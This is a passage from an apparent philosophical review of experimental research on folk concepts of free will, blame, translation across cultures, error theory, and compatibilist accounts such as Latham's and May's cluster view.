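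The study is hard to use as evidence about blame because few people blame a marble. When the marble blocked the door, participants judged it about as favorably when it moved like an agent as when it moved like an object, although they thought the agent-like marble was far freer. Machery and colleagues suggest that people may not consider it wrong to keep a mouse from cheese. The study therefore shows that people can attribute free will when blame is hardly at issue, which counts against the idea that they do so only to blame.

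People also saw the agent-like marble as freer when it helped than when it hindered, the opposite of what we would expect on the motivated account. But only the helpful marble could "see" the mouse struggling with the door, which may have made its intentions clearer. Machery and colleagues speculate that people treat machines and cartoon figures as having minds when little is at stake, but start to reason when blame is at stake. If so, quick impressions of freedom matter least in cases where people blame someone, and the courtroom approach suits those cases better than Machery and colleagues imply.

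### Free and unfree acts from people's own lives

In *Free Will in Everyday Life*, Stillman, Baumeister and Mele (2011) asked participants to write about something they themselves had done, either freely or unfreely. In their accounts, the free acts involved more conscious deliberation than the unfree ones and were more often connected with reaching goals, good outcomes and moral behaviour. Stillman and colleagues see this as support for the idea that free will is a way of controlling one's actions.

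Participants who wrote about their own lives described real acts in circumstances they understood, which is an advantage over judging a story about a distant universe. But blame is usually about what other people do, and people seem to judge their own freedom differently from that of others. They connect their own freedom with good behaviour, while in many experiments they attribute more free will to other people who behave badly. Participants may be taking credit for their successes and blaming their failures on pressure. Their stories may therefore be better evidence of how people excuse themselves than of when they excuse others.

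People's theories can also influence how they describe their own choices. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, point out that philosophers who introspect on the experience of choosing give conflicting accounts of it. Libertarians and compatibilists can hardly experience choosing a sandwich so differently, so at least some of them are probably reading their theory into the experience. Someone who has never studied philosophy could do the same with a theory she learned in church or at school. To study blame more directly, researchers could ask people to describe a time when they stopped blaming somebody and what changed their mind.

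### Free will in print

Researchers could also search large collections of newspapers, novels and conversations for phrases such as "of her own free will". This avoids demand effects, because the writers and speakers were not answering a researcher. Experimental philosophers have studied "cause" this way, but have done much less with "free will". Morse's search of legal rules and Supreme Court opinions is a small-scale version of the method.

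The most informative part of each passage would be what the writer contrasts free will with. If a reporter writes that a witness left the country of her own free will, the article might go on to deny that somebody forced her, or to deny that earlier events caused her decision. The view that free will is mostly unconstrained choice predicts that nearly all the contrasts will be with force, threats and orders. That result would show what people use the phrase to rule out, but a libertarian could reply that writers never mention that choices are undetermined because they take it for granted.

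A search for the phrase "free will" would also miss most cases of blame, because people far more naturally say "she didn't have to do that" or "what else could he do?" than mention free will. Researchers would have to collect accusations and excuses first and then see which facts about the wrongdoer people mention. Even then, published accusations and excuses are often meant to persuade. A lawyer's excuse for a client shows what she expects a jury to accept, which may not be what she accepts herself.

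### Translating "free will"

All these methods are harder to use outside English. *The weirdness of belief in free will*, by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues, found no match for the phrase "free will" in Chinese, Hindi or Mongolian. It also reports that 91% of the participants in studies of belief in free will came from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. According to Vilnius University's *Beyond Free Will* (2022), most researchers use a framework that comes from particular debates in Christianity and European philosophy.

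Translators usually check their work by having someone translate the text back into English. The 44-country survey used a language model for this, and fluent or native speakers also checked four of the translations. Back-translation is good at catching wrong words, but it often misses differences in concepts. If a dictionary pairs a Chinese phrase with "free will", the phrase will come back as "free will" even if Chinese speakers use it for something else.

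Statistical checks have a similar limit. *Assessing the measurement invariance of Free Will and Determinism Plus scale* is a registered report on whether a popular questionnaire works in the same way in four languages. Tests of this kind assume that a person's rating $x$ of a statement depends on the strength of her belief $\theta$:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\tau$ is how readily speakers of a language agree with the statement whatever they believe, $\lambda$ is how closely their agreement follows the belief, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Comparing two countries' averages is fair only if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same in both. But $\theta$ is whatever the statements have in common. If answers to the statements correlate equally strongly in two languages, the questionnaire can pass a test for equal $\tau$ and $\lambda$ even though $\theta$ is belief in free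 will in one language and belief in, say, willpower in the other.

Another solution is to use a more familiar word. In *Being prosocial and happy, and believing in life-determining forces across cultures*, Berniūnas, Rimkevičius and colleagues (2024) asked 1,035 people in China, India, Lithuania, Mongolia and the United States how much choice, luck, chance, fate and gods each determined things like their wealth, health and marriage. Overall, participants considered choice the most important. This suggests that "choice" is easier to use across languages than "free will", but believing that your wealth depends on your choices is very different from blaming a thief for choosing to steal.

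Researchers could instead avoid the phrase "free will" and measure blame directly, though asking about "moral" blame can raise the same translation problem. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, found that the standard Chinese translation of "moral", *daode*, doesn't match the English word. Questions about how severely to punish someone probably translate better. In the survey by Hannikainen and colleagues, several Asian groups wanted about the same punishment for Bill as for Martin. The translation of "free will" can't easily explain that result, so at least some of the differences between cultures probably come from how people judge wrongdoers.

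## Whether false beliefs about free will make the concept mistaken

Nearly all of Nichols and Knobe's participants believed that human choices are undetermined. Suppose that most people believe this about free choices in particular, and that they are wrong. People could still be free but misunderstand what their freedom involves, just as Europeans once saw real whales but wrongly believed they were fish. Or it could be that nobody is free, just as there were no witches, even though Europeans believed that some of their neighbours were witches with powers from the devil.

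Let $F(x)$ mean that the act $x$ is free and $U(x)$ that it is undetermined. People then believe that

$$\forall x\,(F(x) \rightarrow U(x)),$$

or that every free act is undetermined. If no act is undetermined, they can't be right about this and also right that some acts are free. An error theorist keeps the formula and concludes that no act is free, because he thinks that being undetermined is part of what "free" means, as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. His opponent thinks that the formula is just a false belief about free acts. A survey can show that people accept the formula without showing which of the two is right, so step (2) of the four-step argument needs more than evidence about beliefs.

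### Two ways for a word to refer

On a *descriptive* theory of reference, a word refers to whatever fits a description its users accept, and to nothing if nothing fits. The error theorist can argue that people describe free will as a power to make undetermined choices, that this part of the description is essential, and that nobody has such a power. If so, "free will" refers to nothing, just as "witch" does.

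On a *causal-historical* theory, people name something they have encountered, and later speakers use the name for the same kind of thing, however little they know about it. The word "whale", for example, went on referring to the same kind of animal whatever people believed about whales. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, credits Mark Heller with applying this theory to free will. Heller used an example from Hilary Putnam, who imagined discovering that all cats are robots controlled by Martians. Putnam thought we should then say that we had been wrong about what cats are, not that there are no cats. Likewise, if "free" refers to acts of the same kind as standard examples, such as the clerk's unforced theft, then discovering that those acts are determined would not show that they are unfree. But McCormick notes that "free" could still fail to refer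 if the standard examples had too little in common.

Philosophers have had the same dispute about beliefs. Caruso (2015) recounts in *Free Will Eliminativism* how Stephen Stich argued that the ordinary theory of beliefs is so badly wrong that beliefs don't exist. William Lycan replied that people can be wrong about beliefs in many ways and still be talking about them.

Shaun Nichols thinks that neither theory is right for every use of "free will", partly because his experiments with Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon suggest that speakers use different conventions of reference in different sentences. He therefore thinks that Galen Strawson and Manuel Vargas can both be right. Strawson means that nothing fits the usual description when he says that free will doesn't exist, while Vargas is talking about a real ability that people have misdescribed when he says that free will isn't what we thought.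 According to Nichols, practical interests can help to decide which convention to use. He thinks the ordinary belief that choices are undetermined rests on the faulty assumption that we would know if something determined our decisions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) says that philosophers probably use more than one concept of free will. But Nichols's proposal doesn't tell us what to say about the shopkeeper who thinks that his clerk took the money of her own free will. If he only wants to distinguish her from a clerk who had a gun to her head, it is natural to interpret his claim so that it is true. If he wants to show that she deserves to suffer, it matters whether she has the power that he thinks makes her deserve it, and he can't give her that power by choosing a convention.

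Caruso thinks that "free will" fails to refer on either theory. He suggests that people originally named free will from their own experience of acting freely. He argues that without that experience, nobody would have introduced the concept, even if people could still respond to reasons. People using a Ouija board pursue a goal and move the pointer themselves, but they feel that the movement comes from somewhere else. Caruso thinks that if all our actions felt like that, we would have no concept of free will. He also holds that our choices seem undetermined in the experience of acting freely but probably aren't, so he concludes that the name never referred to anything.

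The conclusion doesn't follow if people used "free will" to name whatever goes on in them when they feel free. That could be ordinary decision-making, even if the feeling is misleading, just as people who thought stars were small lights in a dome still named the stars. Caruso could reply that people named a power that is exactly as it feels. But then a description fixes what the term refers to, and the term's history adds nothing to the error theorist's original argument.

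### What people use the concept for

Witches are a problem for the view that standard examples alone determine whether a concept applies to anything. Villagers called real women witches, but we now conclude that there were no witches, rather than that witches existed and had no magic. One reason is that the supposed magic justified putting the women on trial. Sailors, by contrast, could keep using the word "whale" for nearly all the same animals after learning that whales aren't fish.

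People use "free will" for at least two purposes. One is to distinguish unforced acts from forced ones, which would remain possible in a deterministic world. The other is to justify making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. If people think suffering is deserved only when the choice was undetermined, then in a deterministic world nobody would have the free will this purpose requires, just as nobody has the powers attributed to witches.

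Vargas thinks we should correct the concept of free will but keep praising and blaming people. He grants that people's intuitions about free will conflict and that some are incompatibilist. But the purpose of praise and blame is to help people recognize moral considerations and act on them. That purpose doesn't depend on undetermined choices, so Vargas proposes a concept of free will designed to serve it. He differs from natural compatibilists, who think the ordinary concept needs no correction. Otte (2015), in *Experimental Philosophy, Robert Kane, and the Concept of Free Will*, describes such *revisionism* as a minority view.

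In *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will*, Shepherd (2017) compares Vargas's proposal with a method described by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought scientists often have to replace an ordinary concept with a more precise or useful one. In one of Carnap's examples, zoologists replaced a concept of fish that covered most animals living in water with one that excludes whales, because the new concept let them state more general truths.

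An error theorist can accept all this and point out that anyone who makes this argument concedes step (2) for the concept people have now. On the error theorist's view, a judge who sentenced someone yesterday was relying on a false belief, even if a better concept is available tomorrow. The error theorist may also doubt that a useful practice is fair, since blaming people could improve behaviour whether or not they deserve it. A revisionist can reply that useful rules may still require people to respond to what someone has done. A referee awards a penalty because a player committed a foul, although the rule exists to make football a better game. This explains why courts would punish only the guilty, but it doesn't show that the guilty deserve to suffer in the retributivist's sense.

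McCormick thinks different moral concerns motivate these positions. People who want to give up the concept often worry about harming wrongdoers who don't deserve it, while those who want to keep it often worry about victims. She gives priority to victims, so she favours keeping the concept. Her argument may give us a reason to go on saying that wrongdoers are free, but an error theorist will say that a victim's need for someone to be held responsible can't make a wrongdoer deserve punishment.

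### Whether resentment needs a theory of freedom

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, rejected the assumption that blame needs this kind of support. His essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) discusses "optimists", who think that blame and punishment would be justified even if determinism were true, and "pessimists", who think they would not. As Figdor and Phelan point out, he says both sides agree that responsibility requires freedom but mean different things by "freedom".

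Strawson starts from what makes people resentful. If someone treads on my hand out of contempt, I resent the ill will he has shown me. I stop resenting him if I learn that he slipped, though my hand may hurt just as much. I may also suspend resentment if he is a small child or severely mentally ill, because I don't expect the same consideration from him as from most adults. Strawson argues that neither kind of excuse follows from determinism, because a determined world would still contain contempt as well as accidents, and most people in it would be neither small children nor severely mentally ill.

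On Strawson's account, even if many people falsely believe that choices are undetermined, that does not make their resentment mistaken, because resentment is a response to ill will, and ill will exists. Fear of ghosts, by contrast, is mistaken if there are no ghosts. Strawson also thought that a theoretical belief could not make people give up such attitudes altogether, and that if people could give them up, they would have to decide whether to do so by asking what human life would gain or lose. The finding that texts against free will have little or no effect on punishment fits his view, though those texts hardly changed what people believed.

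The hardest cases for Strawson are those where people feel less resentment because of a wrongdoer's history. When readers learn that a murderer's parents beat him throughout his childhood, many feel some pity for him, although he showed contempt for his victim and is neither a child nor insane. Greene and Cohen would say his history reveals that forces beyond his control made him who he is, as they did everyone else. Strawson could answer that the abuse damaged the man's ability to care about others, which is not true of everyone. Both explanations fit the pity, so it doesn't show that resentment depends on a belief about ultimate causes. Strawson's account is also more convincing for resentment than for a ten-year prison sentence, because ill will may be enough to make my anger appropriate but not enough to justify the state in making someone suffer.

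### Latham's argument that general error is impossible

Latham (2019), in *The Conceptual Impossibility of Free Will Error Theory*, goes further and argues that most of our judgments that an act was free could not be false. He thinks "free will" means roughly whatever most of those judgments track. People tend to call acts free when someone acts for her own reasons, does what she wants or has thought about the alternatives, and unfree when someone is tied up, coerced or controlled by an illness. These groups of acts clearly differ, and since free will on his view is whatever makes the difference, most of the judgments are true. Particular ones can still be false, for instance if a witness calls a clerk free because he can't see a robber's gun.

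The argument relies on two claims that an error theorist would dispute. One is that the way we distinguish free from unfree acts is not defective and should not change. Latham assumes this and leaves its defense for another paper. The other is that the meaning depends only on what the judgments track. Accusations of witchcraft probably tracked something too, such as being poor, old and unpopular, so if "witch" meant whatever most accusations tracked, there would have been witches.

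Latham could answer that we still care about the difference between free and unfree acts, whereas nobody now needs a word for the women whom villagers accused. If a friend stands on your foot, you will want to know whether she decided to do it or somebody pushed her, even if you are convinced of determinism. This seems right, but it supports using the concept only for sorting acts. Latham says he has in mind much more than moral responsibility. He mentions advertising that influences us without our noticing, which we dislike because it seems to interfere with our freedom. The wider the practice, the more plausible it is that some of it would survive. But deserved punishment is the part that matters to the four-step argument, and the survival of the rest doesn't show that deserved punishment is justified.

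Latham allows that there may be two concepts of free will. The *social* concept tracks differences that matter to us in everyday life, while the *metaphysical* concept tracks a deep feature of acts, such as being undetermined. He compares them to two ways of thinking about water and ice. A chemist may say that both are H₂O, but a customer who asks for water will be surprised to get a glass of ice. In a weak version of his thesis, both concepts matter, and an error theory may be true of the metaphysical one. In a strong version, only the social concept matters, because scientists don't need to classify our acts by whether they are determined, whereas chemists do need to classify water and ice together. An incompatibilist would reply that we need the metaphysical concept in ethics to determine who deserves to suffer.

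Latham accepts some surprising consequences. He imagines aliens called Dromes who control everyone's conscious and unconscious thoughts. He thinks we still have free will if they have always done so, but that if they haven't, a person they began to control tomorrow would not be free. Latham is more cautious in a later paper, *Indirect Compatibilism*. He writes that if many people discovered that an evil demon was behind all the inputs to their minds, they would take this as proof that they lack free will, and he takes no position on whether they would be right.

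### A concept that depends on what our world is like

The Dromes illustrate what Latham calls a *conditional* concept, one whose requirements for freedom depend on what the actual world is like. With this concept, if our world is undetermined and we have libertarian free will, then free will requires libertarian powers in every possible world. If our world is deterministic, ordinary abilities such as acting for reasons are enough. The table shows what someone with this concept would say about people in various possible worlds, assuming that everyone in the undetermined ones has libertarian powers and everyone in the deterministic ones has the ordinary abilities.

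| If our own world is | People in an undetermined world are | People in a deterministic world are |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | Free | Not free |
| Deterministic | Free | Free |

Someone who believes our world is undetermined will reason from the first row and say that people in Universe A are not free, so she will sound like an incompatibilist. But if she learned that our world is deterministic, she would move to the second row and conclude that we are free anyway. People in our world count as free on either row, so discovering that determinism is true could not establish an error theory.

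The physical world might also turn out to be undetermined without anyone having libertarian powers, for example if chance events never affected decisions in the right way. Latham's 2019 wording doesn't cover this case, but his book *Indirect Freedom* seems to. According to a summary on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, the book claims that free will requires libertarian powers only if people really have them. The book's second thesis is that an act can be free even when an automatic process causes it, provided that conscious thought has shaped that process in the right way. For instance, a woman who has thought carefully about moving abroad may pack her boxes freely while thinking about something else.

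The idea of a conditional concept of free will came partly from an experiment by Adina Roskies and Nichols (2008), which Figdor and Phelan describe. One group read that eminent scientists in another universe had become convinced that earlier events completely cause every decision. The other group read that scientists in our own universe had become convinced of this about us. Both groups assumed that the scientists were right and rated statements about whether people in the universe they had read about could be responsible, blameworthy and free. Participants tended to deny responsibility and free will to people in the other universe, but were significantly less willing to deny them to people in ours.

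The conditional concept predicts this, but so do several other explanations. People may be reluctant to stop blaming those around them, but not strangers in another universe. Our own world is also more concrete to us, and people generally attribute more responsibility in concrete cases. Or participants may not really have imagined that our world is deterministic, because most were sure that it isn't.

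People might also change their minds for a good reason. Van Inwagen, known for his argument for incompatibilism, wrote that if science gave us compelling evidence for determinism, we should become compatibilists. Latham cites this as a rare case of a philosopher drawing the distinction he has in mind. But van Inwagen may be surer that people are responsible than that his argument is sound. If so, evidence for determinism would convince him that incompatibilism had been false all along, and he would not need a concept whose requirements depend on which world is actual.

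Figdor and Phelan's first study similarly compared Earth with the planet Erta. Participants attributed more responsibility, blame and praise to people on Earth, but not significantly more free will. We would expect this pattern if people were reluctant to give up blame, whereas a conditional concept of *free will* should also have raised attributions of free will. However, the study is only weak evidence against the conditional concept, because it wasn't meant to test determinism and the stories about Erta didn't say explicitly that earlier events completely cause every decision.

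Latham reports a more direct test in which people judged various worlds while making different assumptions about our own. Most (81.6%) thought our universe is undetermined. This majority denied free will to people in a merely imagined deterministic world, as expected. A conditional concept should have led them to say that we would have free will if our own world turned out to be deterministic, but they were unsure.

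The minority who thought our universe is deterministic provide a better test. Latham asked them to suppose that it is undetermined and then judge people in a different, deterministic universe. If they had the conditional concept, they should have denied that those people are free. Reluctance to give up blame would give them no reason to deny this, because nobody in our world would lose responsibility under either answer. These participants were also unsure. Latham attributes this to a conflict between what they believe about our world and what they were supposing. That is possible, but the task may also have confused them, or the group may have been evenly divided. The result gives the conditional concept some support but does not show that people have it.

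Researchers could ask everyone about the same distant, deterministic universe and vary only whether participants suppose that ours is deterministic too. The act should be harmless, such as choosing lunch, so that nobody has a reason to blame the person who does it. If more people called the act free when they supposed that our universe is deterministic, neither concreteness nor the wish to blame would easily explain the difference. But these participants might still want to see themselves as free, and calling the inhabitants of the other universe unfree would suggest that they are unfree too.

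### A concept without strict requirements

The dispute so far has been about whether free will requires undetermined choices, but the concept may have no strict requirements at all. Joshua May (2014) proposed that people look for two features in judging whether an act is free. *Liberty* means having at least two genuine options, and *Ensurance* means that the act depends in the right way on the agent's own mind and circumstances. On his view, people call an act free if both are present and unfree if both are absent, but the answer is unclear if only one is present. Otte thinks this counts against Kane, whose method assumes that free will has a definition.

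May varied Liberty by describing a universe that repeatedly starts over, in which events either must or need not happen the same way each time. He varied Ensurance by having a woman steal a necklace either after ordinary deliberation or because brainwashing gave her a powerful urge. Each feature led people to attribute more free will. But brainwashing also involves manipulation by someone else, so Shepherd ran a new study without it and added consciousness as a third feature.

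Shepherd analysed the answers of 456 people who read about Mr Q, a man who sometimes shouts obscenities when he is angry and wishes he didn't. His boss makes him angry, and Mr Q will lose his job if he swears. The mechanism that controls his impulses is conscious in some versions and unconscious in others. It either works and he stays silent, or fails and he swears. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether he acted of his own free will. The averages were as follows.

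| Mr Q's impulse control | Undetermined universe | Deterministic universe |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, and it works | 5.51 | 4.61 |
| Unconscious, and it works | 4.63 | 3.49 |
| Conscious, but it fails | 4.76 | 3.50 |
| Unconscious, and it fails | 4.45 | 2.88 |

All three features mattered, but the type of universe made the largest difference, about 1.2 points on average, compared with about 0.7 for each of the other two. When participants chose which facts had been relevant to their answer, 76% of those who read about a deterministic universe included the universe, compared with 41% of the others. Shepherd concludes that the results favour incompatibilism about the ordinary concept more than compatibilism, and that they are hard to explain by bypassing alone. However, participants read in the story that Mr Q's universe "might be relevant", which may have encouraged them to treat it as relevant.

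Averages like these don't prove that individual people have a concept without strict requirements. Suppose half of the participants think free will requires an undetermined choice and give Mr Q a 2 when his choice is determined, while the other half think determinism is irrelevant and give him a 6. The average is 4, the same as if everyone were unsure and gave him a 4. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask each person about several versions of the case and see whether that person's ratings change gradually or all at once.

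If individual people do have a cluster concept, we can represent it with a score. Let $L$, $E$ and $C$ equal 1 when Liberty, Ensurance and consciousness are present and 0 when they are absent, and let each have a weight $w$. Someone calls an act free if

$$w_L L + w_E E + w_C C \ge t,$$

where $t$ is the threshold. Liberty is strictly necessary only if the other two features together can't reach the threshold, that is, if $w_E + w_C < t$. When Mr Q consciously controlled himself in the deterministic universe, his average was 4.61, slightly above the midpoint. If the midpoint is the threshold, Liberty was not necessary.

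On a cluster account, then, if we discovered that nobody makes undetermined choices, it would not follow that all attributions of free will are false. An error theorist would also have to show that we have too few of the other features. But many acts that now seem clearly free would become borderline cases. The clerk who steals after thinking it over might still count as acting freely, while someone who acts on a sudden unconscious impulse might not.

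How much this matters depends on how people use the judgment. A borderline case of freedom may be enough to justify annoyance with someone. A court that imprisons people because they deserve it arguably needs a clearer case, just as it needs stronger evidence of guilt than a neighbour needs to suspect someone. Someone could therefore reject the error theory of free will and still think that determinism weakens the justification for retributive punishment.
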